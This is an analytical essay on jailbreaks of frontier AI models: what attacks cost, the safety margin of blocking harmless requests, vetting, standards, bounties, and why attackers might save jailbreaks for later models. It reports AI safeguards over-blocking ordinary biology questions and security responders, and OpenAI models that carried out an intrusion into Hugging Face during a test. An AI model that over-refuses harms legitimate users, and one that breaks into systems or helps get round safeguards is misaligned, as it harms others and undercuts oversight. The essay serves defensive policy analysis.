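His main reason is that this kind of attack requires much more of the attacker than the kind researchers used to study. In older work on image recognition, an attacker added faint noise to a picture and needed only one wrong label to succeed. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the request and give thousands of words of help, while separate monitors check its reasoning and its answers. The attacker has to get past both the model and the monitors repeatedly.

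Gleave also points out that developers can now fix jailbreaks quickly. They can cheaply retrain the separate classifiers around a large model to resist a new jailbreak, rather than retrain the model itself, which is slow and expensive.

His view is compatible with the results of Nasr and colleagues. Several of the defences they broke were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. A prompt injection can succeed by causing a single wrong action, so it is closer to the one wrong label than to weeks of help with a weapon.

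Giving defenders an advantage is also far from reducing attackers' success to near zero. Gleave says current safeguards probably aren't enough against a state or a very well-funded criminal gang. He expects attackers to put in more work as models become more capable and a successful jailbreak becomes more valuable. His opinion deserves weight because he runs tests of this kind and has reversed a position he held for years. But it is a forecast of how defences will develop, and the tests so far are too small to confirm it.

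### What strictness costs ordinary users

Anthropic came close to a near-zero policy for biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and its tests suggested that the model could significantly help a malicious user. The system passes blocked questions to a less capable Claude model.

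The policy caught many harmless questions. The Verge found that Fable 5 would not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, how mRNA vaccines work or what causes hay fever, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). When Gleave asked how sake is fermented, the system treated the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model.

These blocks were less disruptive than they sound, since the weaker model could usually answer. Someone asking about hay fever loses very little, but a scientist designing a drug loses much more because the weaker model may not be able to do the work.

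Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and dangerous ones usually score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, an attacker who disguises a request so that its score drops from 80 to 55 gets an answer. If the developer blocks everything above 30, it stops the disguised request but also blocks every honest request that scores between 30 and 70.

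Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made the margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. It also says that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and that the company's classifiers make successful jailbreaks very costly. Even a developer that accepts wrongly blocking many users therefore explains its safeguards partly in terms of attack cost.

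Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. If a service had a million sessions a day and ten of them were dangerous, even a 4% rate would interrupt about 4,000 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. That many interruptions might not be justified to prevent ransomware, but they may be to prevent a weapon that could kill a million people.

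### Whether the price can fall

A developer can wrongly block fewer users without weakening its safeguards if its classifiers get better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on them. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but still not with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

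Anthropic says that waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks or months. The wide margin let programmers and other users use the model in the meantime. This is a good argument for starting with strict safeguards, because a developer can loosen them later but can't retract answers the model has already given.

Cybersecurity followed a similar path. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of this reduction came from a policy change rather than better classification, since Anthropic began allowing the model to look for software flaws while still blocking requests for exploits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that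 the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

It is hard to verify whether the protection stayed the same. A test large enough to show that users face 55% fewer blocks may be far too small to show that a determined attacker's chance of success has doubled from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

Reacting strongly to every jailbreak also has drawbacks. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June because Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic later found in its own tests that older and weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

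Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government had to act before the tests were complete. But if the conclusion is right, everyone lost access to the model because of a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. The fix also made Fable 5 interrupt routine programming more often. A near-zero policy is easier to defend if it counts only successes that substantially help an attacker.

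### When safeguards block defenders

In cybersecurity, strict safeguards can help attackers by hindering defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. It says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

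The team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not name the American model that had failed to help. OpenAI later found that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test in which it had reduced their refusals of cybersecurity requests. The attacking models therefore had weaker safeguards than the American model the defenders had tried to use.

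Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to switch models quickly. A hospital or a small business might not.

This means that developers should count a blocked defender as a harm to security as well as an inconvenience. If a two-day delay lets an intruder steal more data, the safeguard has contributed to the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. It doesn't follow that developers should remove cybersecurity safeguards.

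### Why biology suits a stricter goal than cybersecurity

The cost of near-zero success depends on how much dangerous requests resemble legitimate ones. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score, and the scores of harmful and legitimate requests form two bell curves of equal width. In one field, the centres of the curves are six standard deviations apart, so they barely overlap. In another, they are only three apart. The table shows how many legitimate requests the developer would have to block to reach a given miss rate:

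| Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked, little overlap | Legitimate requests blocked, more overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 54% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 90% |

When the curves for a field barely overlap, a developer can get attack success very close to zero and still serve most honest users, but with more overlap the same goal makes the model nearly useless for that field.

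Biology is closer to the first case. Gleave points to a SecureBio scheme that sorts biological questions into tiers. Anyone may ask how to grow cells in a dish. Only trusted users should get help with work such as antibiotic resistance, which could lead to better drugs or a more dangerous germ. Some questions, such as how to weaponise anthrax, have almost no legitimate use, so a model can refuse them all. Few customers need the middle tier either, so a wide margin affects few of them.

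The separation is far from perfect. Anthropic notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that they developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The separation is even harder in chemistry. International conventions openly list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, and ordinary industry uses much of it too.

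Cybersecurity overlaps the most. In an account of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment at Fable 5's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block until better controls on access exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
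| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to an attack | Allow, and treat any block as a likely error |

Even the first group contains techniques that defenders regularly use, such as avoiding detection. In the second, the same request may be part of a crime or of legitimate paid work, depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. The log analysis that Hugging Face needed would belong in the last group, but another provider's safeguards blocked it because attack logs are full of attack commands.

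AI companies also have a commercial reason to accept more risk in cybersecurity. Programming is one of the main things people pay them for, and Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing an ordinary driver. A company that blocked everything resembling a rootkit would lose many honest programmers as customers.

The harm differs too. Many cyberattacks do limited damage that victims can repair, and national-scale damage usually takes many queries. Developers can therefore reasonably aim to raise attack cost for most cybercrime, and aim for near-zero attack success on the few requests that could disable something like a power grid. For biological weapons, near-zero success is worth pursuing even though nobody can prove that a developer has reached it.

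### Separating people instead of requests

A developer that knows who is asking can treat identical-looking requests differently. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company has recently expanded the verification programmes through which biologists and security specialists can apply.

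If a developer can give most professional virologists access through a separate programme, it can refuse nearly every virology request from the general public without holding back much research.

Gleave suggests a less formal version in which customers earn trust over time. A new customer who asks for an exploit would get a cautious answer, while someone with a long record of legitimate security work would get the benefit of the doubt. He thinks this is mainly an engineering and business problem, though intermediaries would have to start telling developers which customer sent each request.

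Vetting works best for planned work. A company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval, so it would have to enrol beforehand, which small organisations may not think to do. Vetted accounts are also more valuable to thieves, since a stolen one provides help that the public model refuses. An insider with scientific training, such as the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, is the sort of person who would pass the checks, so the developer has to keep monitoring users after it approves them.

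## Setting the level that counts as enough

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. AI companies, governments and outside testers have published standards for this decision. Most specify what the developer has to show, but none of the main ones sets a minimum attack cost.

### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties its requirements to what a model can do. The first threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. For such a model, the developer should give a "strong argument" that it won't make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require evidence that attackers can't reliably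 jailbreak the model for long.

The next threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists able to develop new weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. Safeguards should then also hold against well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities. Once models can automate the work of leading research teams, the argument should also cover groups backed by the most powerful states.

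Four other standards cover similar topics: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), AISI's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards (2025), and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Standard | Attackers covered | What the developer has to show | Numbers |
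|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals and small teams, then well-resourced teams and states as models improve | A strong argument that they won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | None for attack cost |
| OpenAI | People with basic technical training, then experts as models improve | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
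| Google DeepMind | For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attackers with low to medium resources | A safety case showing that the risk is acceptable | None for attack cost |
| AISI | Whichever attackers the developer names | Evidence that safeguards meet a stated requirement, and a plan to keep checking them | None |
| EU code | Malicious actors in general | That risks meet acceptance criteria the company has set for itself | None for attack cost |

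The only figures in the table define severe harm. To turn them into a required attack cost, a developer would have to estimate how many people would attempt such harm and how much the model would help them, as in the uplift model. Developers could also interpret words such as "significantly" and "sufficiently" differently. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, one developer might call the increase significant and another might not. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment and recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

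The safety case by Clymer and colleagues would replace these words with a limit on expected harm, but it leaves the developer to choose the limit. One option is to require that the new model, with its safeguards, pose no more risk than a less capable model whose risk the developer already accepts without safeguards. This comparison is concrete, but it is only as sound as the earlier decision to accept that model's risk.

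Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In May 2025 it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. These were meant for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, and they also covered theft by non-state attackers.

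In February 2026 the company separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the first threshold, it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed.

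That plan is easier to check than a "strong argument", because red-teamers can run the same attacks on old and new classifiers. But matching the old classifiers may not be enough as models improve. Under the basic test, if a new model gives twice the uplift, the attack cost has to double to deter the same attacker.

### A minimum for every developer

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a lower goal that is easier to test. It requires a model to resist known, accessible attacks that other developers already block. These attacks, and easily discovered variations of them, should not give anyone reliable, practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone with a search engine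 could find some of these techniques in about fifteen minutes.

A minimum standard for safeguards is easier to define than a sufficient one because a developer can fail it regardless of who the attackers are. If a cheap, public method reliably unlocks help with nerve agents, we can tell that the safeguards are inadequate without estimating how many terrorists there are. To show that safeguards are sufficient, a developer would have to consider every serious attacker and every way past the safeguards, including unpublished methods. Timm and colleagues therefore treat failing the minimum as proof that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but don't treat meeting it as proof that the model is secure.

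The standard also looks achievable. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two best-defended models in its July test, so two companies have each had two models in a row that resisted these attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. That seems reasonable, since suppliers would only have to match what their competitors can already do.

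The standard's main weakness is that it depends on what the industry already does. If every developer neglected the same kind of attack, a model vulnerable to it could still pass. The first version also leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI plans to expand the standard as attackers and defenders develop new methods.

FAR.AI labels its cost estimates weak (under $500), moderate ($500 to $5,000) or strong (over $5,000). These bands are for interpreting its cost tables and are not part of the Minimal Standard.

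Safeguards rated "strong" may not be strong enough to deter catastrophic misuse. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can have almost $30,000, nearly six times the minimum attack cost for a strong rating. The same safeguards can also receive different ratings depending on how the attacker works. FAR.AI estimates that a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $581 (moderate) if the attacker screens candidates first and about $6,200 (strong) if not. FAR.AI had already found jailbreaks that beat these safeguards.

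The floor also depends on the size of the test. With a tenth as many candidates, FAR.AI's floor for Claude Fable 5 would have been about $1,420, which is in the moderate band.

### Grading a single jailbreak

After the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading such jailbreaks. It developed this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four measures:

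| Measure | What raises the score | Closest term in the basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives attackers abilities that existing tools don't | Uplift |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or types of attack | Value of reusing the jailbreak |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI | Attack cost |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Attack cost |

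The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 however easy it is to carry out.

Only two of the measures concern attack cost. Discoverability reflects the resources an attacker needs to obtain the technique, and ease of weaponization reflects the resources needed to use it. A technique gets the lowest discoverability score if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential. If someone then posts it online, its score immediately rises to the highest level, even though the model hasn't changed.

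Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, it would have given attackers a major advantage. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbroken model that finds it gives attackers no new capability, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

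By the same reasoning, the jailbreak that led to the restrictions on Fable 5 would probably get a low score, because Anthropic found that older models could produce the same demonstration. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge its danger, though it also serves Anthropic's interests.

Adding the scores can hide important differences. A powerful jailbreak that takes months to find could get the same total as a modest one that anyone can copy from a forum. The first might matter more if the attacker is a state, and the second if thousands of petty criminals use it. Graders can raise a level when the total is too low for the danger, but this relies on the kind of judgment the scale was meant to standardise.

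The draft also gives more weight to help that experts can use than to help that benefits only novices. This suits cybersecurity, where skilled attackers are common. In biology it could leave out much of the danger, because a jailbreak that helps only novices could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for other catastrophic risks, but a scale for biology would need a different measure of capability gain.

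### What a market price would show

Clymer and colleagues come closest to setting a minimum price for jailbreaks. In effect, no working universal jailbreak should stay on sale at a price a novice could pay. Their hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. It then trains the model and its classifiers to block the jailbreaks it finds this way. Its red team also gets a novice's budget, which it may spend on black markets.

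FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Someone who buys a finished jailbreak needs neither that software nor the skill to use it, so a black-market price better measures what the least skilled attackers would have to pay.

The price of a jailbreak can be far below the cost of finding it. If someone spends $14,200 on a search and sells 100 copies, $142 per copy covers the expense. A developer that counted only the search cost would overestimate a buyer's attack cost a hundredfold.

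If the developer finds no jailbreaks for sale, it learns much less. People who find jailbreaks may keep them, trade them privately or give them away, and some sellers may refuse to deal with strangers. Offers can also be fake, so a low advertised price doesn't prove that a cheap jailbreak exists.

Buying jailbreaks gives people a reason to look for more of them. If finding one takes an expert three weeks, or $12,000 of labour, and the developer pays nearly $30,000, the expert makes a profit of nearly $18,000. The expert could also sell copies to criminals before the developer's fix takes effect. Still, 50 purchases a year at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, and the money would be well spent if the purchases prevented even a small risk of a mass-casualty attack.

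### What a bounty reveals

A bounty is a legal way to buy jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on rules they can't see.

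Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open but pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

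When someone wins a bounty, the developer learns that a person with the winner's skill can break the safeguards for no more than the winner spent. But an unclaimed prize doesn't show that a jailbreak would cost more than the prize to find. Suppose a bounty offers $15,000, the top prize in a programme Anthropic announced in 2024, and an expert thinks they have a 10% chance of winning. The attempt is worth $1,500 to them on average, which pays for 15 hours of work at $100 an hour. They may sensibly stop after two days, even if a month of work would succeed.

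The public often can't tell whether anyone has won a bounty. Anthropic's agreement for its weapons bounty forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Companies also have a reason to underrate jailbreaks, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Some skilled people stay away because of the agreements, so an unclaimed prize is even weaker evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would grade jailbreaks, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people find and how quickly companies fix them.

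Bounties may also understate what the most capable attackers can do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build a system that would find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of participants in the company's bounty programme combined. Anthropic finished the system in October 2026 and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. The system beat the human results in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

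An attacker with a similar system might therefore need far less time than bounty results suggest. Anthropic may have had advantages outsiders lack, such as detailed knowledge of its own classifiers and no risk of a ban. But a state could build its own system, and criminals may eventually be able to rent one.

### Whether $14,200 is enough

Suppose that finding one universal jailbreak in a leading model costs $14,200 on average, the same as FAR.AI's floor. Whether that is enough to deter misuse depends on the attacker.

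A novice with $30,000 who needs $20,000 for equipment and materials would have only $10,000 left for the search. That is less than the average cost, but the novice might be lucky. For a search in random order, the chance of success is:

**1 − e^(−10,000 ÷ 14,200) ≈ 51%**

The price alone can't reliably stop a novice with that much money. Most novices probably have much less, and one who could spend only $1,000 on the search would have about a 7% chance of success.

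Lack of skill and the risk of a ban probably protect against novices better than the price does. A novice would have to build software like FAR.AI's and then send thousands of suspicious requests. If monitors caught 1% of them, 2,000 requests would lead to about 20 bans. So $14,200 is probably enough for most novices when the developer also monitors accounts and keeps banned users out, but not if novices can buy a finished jailbreak for $142.

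Nobody has published good evidence on black-market prices for universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models, or on how long real novices take to find one. FAR.AI's floor applies only to the models it tested. Gemini 4 Neon came out four months later, and Gray Swan reports that 6.2% of single jailbreak attempts on it obtained help with biological weapons.

An attack cost of $14,200 is too low to deter a ransomware group. Coveware's figures imply that an extortion attempt brings in about $87,000 on average, so the group would recover its costs if every six jailbreaks it bought led to one extra attempt. If each jailbreak led to ten extra attempts, the attack cost would have to exceed $870,000 to remove the profit. Fixing jailbreaks within days may be more practical than raising the cost that high, because it limits how many victims a group can attack with each one.

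The missing figure is how many more victims a group could attack with a leading model than with a free open-weight one. If that number is close to zero, the group won't pay $14,200 but will carry out the attacks anyway. Anthropic's policy offers little guidance because none of its four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

A wealthy sect like Aum Shinrikyo could easily afford a $14,200 search, which would take about 0.3% of a $5 million weapons budget. It could also gain a great deal from a model's help, because it would have money and laboratories but few experts. This makes it more worrying than a novice, who can't afford much, or a state with an established weapons programme, which needs little help.

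Such a group also falls between the two thresholds in Anthropic's policy. A sect that wanted to make anthrax would be as well resourced as the teams considered at the second threshold, but anthrax is a known weapon of the kind covered by the first. The first threshold requires the developer to consider only individuals and relatively small teams, so a developer could meet that standard without testing its safeguards against a group that can hire experts and keep trying for years.

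Delay might deter a sect better than price, since Aum's leaders were impatient. A developer that fixed each jailbreak quickly would force the sect to keep finding new ones while it struggled with the laboratory work. To judge whether that is enough, the developer would need to know how many such groups exist and how much current models help people with some scientific training. The 2025 laboratory trial can't be used to estimate that help, because its participants had little experience and only eight weeks.

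No price would deter a state, so raising the minimum attack cost from $14,200 to $1 million would make almost no difference. How much the model would help matters more, and a state with money but few specialists could gain as much as a sect. For models with the most dangerous abilities, a developer would do better to limit those abilities to vetted users and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the level that RAND designed to withstand standard operations by leading state agencies. A developer would probably need help from intelligence agencies to find out which governments lack the expertise its model offers, since weapons programmes keep their failures secret.

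## Keeping the cost high enough after release

FAR.AI's July 2026 search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported one that had made the model help with cyberattacks. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI had left out adaptive attacks, but a developer that relied only on the July result would have overestimated its protection. Developers have to keep measuring attack cost for as long as people use a model.

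### Why attack costs change

Release greatly increases the number of people looking for jailbreaks. Suppose each person who searches has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a universal one. The chance that at least one person succeeds is then about 10% in a red team of 100 and more than 99% among 5,000 users. Most of those users may be hobbyists who mean no harm, but Clymer and colleagues point out that attackers can use the jailbreaks that hobbyists share.

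Someone who obtains a shared jailbreak doesn't have to find one themselves. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends grading jailbreaks partly by how far they have spread. The range runs from a method held by a single sophisticated team to a prompt anyone can copy from the internet. At that point, an attack that first took weeks of expert work takes a few minutes.

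AI systems also do a growing share of the searching, which reduces the human work an attack requires.

Attackers gain more from breaking a more capable model, so an attack cost that deters them today may be too low once a better model comes out.

Better safeguards raise the attack cost again. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks and promotes its own scanner for them, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before the test was complete.

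Skilled attackers have had more success than those counts suggest. According to CNAS, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Fable 5, they took hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks. Skilled attackers can therefore find a new jailbreak within days even when a new model resists most old attacks.

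### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a developer's safeguards suddenly failed, building on their uplift model, which estimates risk from the time attackers spend. Simulated attackers start projects at random times, and on a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak. Before that day, safeguards slow the attackers' progress. Afterwards, the attackers continue from where they are, progressing as if the model had no safeguards.

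Suppose each month of work with an unguarded model adds 0.5 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and safeguards triple the time this progress takes. After six months with safeguards, the novice has a 1% chance. If a jailbreak then fully bypasses the safeguards, one more month raises the chance to 1.5%, instead of about 1.2% with the safeguards still working.

Across many simulated runs, the yearly risk rises quickly after the jailbreak appears, then settles at a higher level. In the published example, the risk crosses the developer's limit after three months, so a developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time.

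Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response arbitrarily, and the three months depend on the inputs to their example, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates. It would also have to notice the jailbreak quickly, because the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, even if the developer doesn't yet know about it. If attackers keep the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a one-month response will finish more than a week too late.

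The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract many people at once, and the risk might then cross the limit much sooner.

Attackers can also keep the answers they get. Someone who expects a fix could save 200 answers in an afternoon and work from them for a year, although after the fix they could no longer ask the model why an experiment failed.

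### When harm can follow within days

Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Suppose an attack takes three days and the developer fixes the jailbreak 30 days after someone publishes it. Everyone who starts in the first 27 days has time to finish. If the fix takes one day and works, nobody who starts after publication can finish.

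The safety case's daily updates would be fast enough in this example but too slow for an attack that takes ten hours. They also can't fix a jailbreak that the developer doesn't know about.

Protection against such threats has to be in place beforehand. A developer can reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users and let automated monitors suspend an account without waiting for a human reviewer. Companies and governments can also make likely targets harder to damage, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. This reduces the chance that an attack will succeed or the harm it will do, even if every safeguard on the model fails, though it doesn't raise the cost of a jailbreak.

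### Attackers who wait for a better model

An attacker who finds a jailbreak may do better to save it, because using it gives the developer a chance to notice and fix it, and a later model may be far more useful to the attacker. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

A saved jailbreak may stop working because the developer improves its classifiers, someone else reports the weakness, or the method fails on a new model. The essay gives the jailbreak a half-life of h months, meaning its chance of still working halves every h months.

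Meanwhile, the model's help becomes more valuable. The essay assumes that its value grows by the same amount each time AI capability doubles, which takes d months. Help worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If the attacker waits t months, the expected value of the jailbreak, as a multiple of its value today, is:

**2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d)**

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more the help is worth. The delay that gives the highest expected value is:

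**t = h ÷ ln 2 − d, or zero if this is negative**

The essay used a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its November estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). With that estimate, the best delay for a jailbreak with a half-life of six months is 6 ÷ 0.693 − 3.6, or about five months.

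| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | The same |
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 85% | 1.02 times |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 1.34 times |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 24 months | 31 months | 41% | 3.9 times |

If the half-life is less than about 2.5 months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

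If attackers do save jailbreaks, the attacks developers observe understate what attackers could do. A developer might see no successful attacks for six months and conclude that its safeguards are strong, while several groups are saving working jailbreaks to use on a later model. According to the essay, some capable attackers may not have started looking for jailbreaks yet, because current models aren't useful enough to them.

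### Whether attackers would really wait

Nobody has published a measured half-life for secret jailbreaks. In 0DIN's tests, the number of working jailbreaks fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by up to 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Secret jailbreaks probably last longer than the ones 0DIN tested, since developers have had less chance to learn about them. Even a public jailbreak can last where safeguards are weak. One published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

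The evidence for the doubling time is better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would alter the five-month delay by only about 11 days. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the value of a model's help with a biological weapon may grow much more slowly. The essay assumes that this value grows by a certain amount in each doubling time. If that growth took 12 months, an attacker with a six-month half-life would do best not to wait at all.

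The essay acknowledges that the value may not grow steadily either. If a model's help with fraud could never be worth more than twice what it is today, a fraudster would have no reason to wait longer than 3.6 months. If the value doubled whenever capability did, anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 3.6 months would gain by waiting indefinitely.

For a mass-casualty weapon, a sudden jump in a model's value may be more realistic. A model may be almost worthless to a novice until it can get them past one crucial laboratory step, and then worth all the money they have. The novice would do best to save a jailbreak for a model that can do this, even if the jailbreak would probably stop working before then.

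The reward for waiting can also be small. With a six-month half-life, the best delay raises the expected value by only 34% and leaves a 44% chance that the jailbreak will be useless. A ransomware gang may prefer the money now. Groups can break up or get caught while they wait, and a 5% chance of that each month would shorten the best delay from 5.1 months to 2.4.

State agencies seem the most likely to wait, because they can keep permanent teams and store jailbreaks as they store software flaws. The essay cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that undisclosed software flaws last a median of about five years. But even a state doesn't have to choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later if it can use it on a few important targets without the developer noticing.

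### Finding jailbreaks that nobody has used

A developer can't detect a jailbreak by monitoring customers while an attacker is saving it for later use. The developer has to find the same weakness itself or hear about it from someone else.

In the safety case, red-teamers keep working after release and may spend months looking for one jailbreak. They can search the internet and black markets, as attackers would. The developer pays these contractors a wage plus a bonus for the risk they uncover, and drops those who perform much worse than their colleagues. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because shareholders might not want to find a problem that delays a product.

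If this work cut the half-life of a typical jailbreak from six months to two, attackers would do best to use new jailbreaks immediately. Misuse might rise for a while, but it would involve weaker models, and the developer could fix the vulnerabilities before releasing more dangerous models.

The developer also needs to know whether its fixes work, which is hard to test if red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak they find and giving each variation to a different tester. The developer can then see how well its fixes work across many cases.

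### How quickly developers can respond

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the public can't tell how quickly companies fix jailbreaks. The best-documented case is Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended after the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with additional limits.

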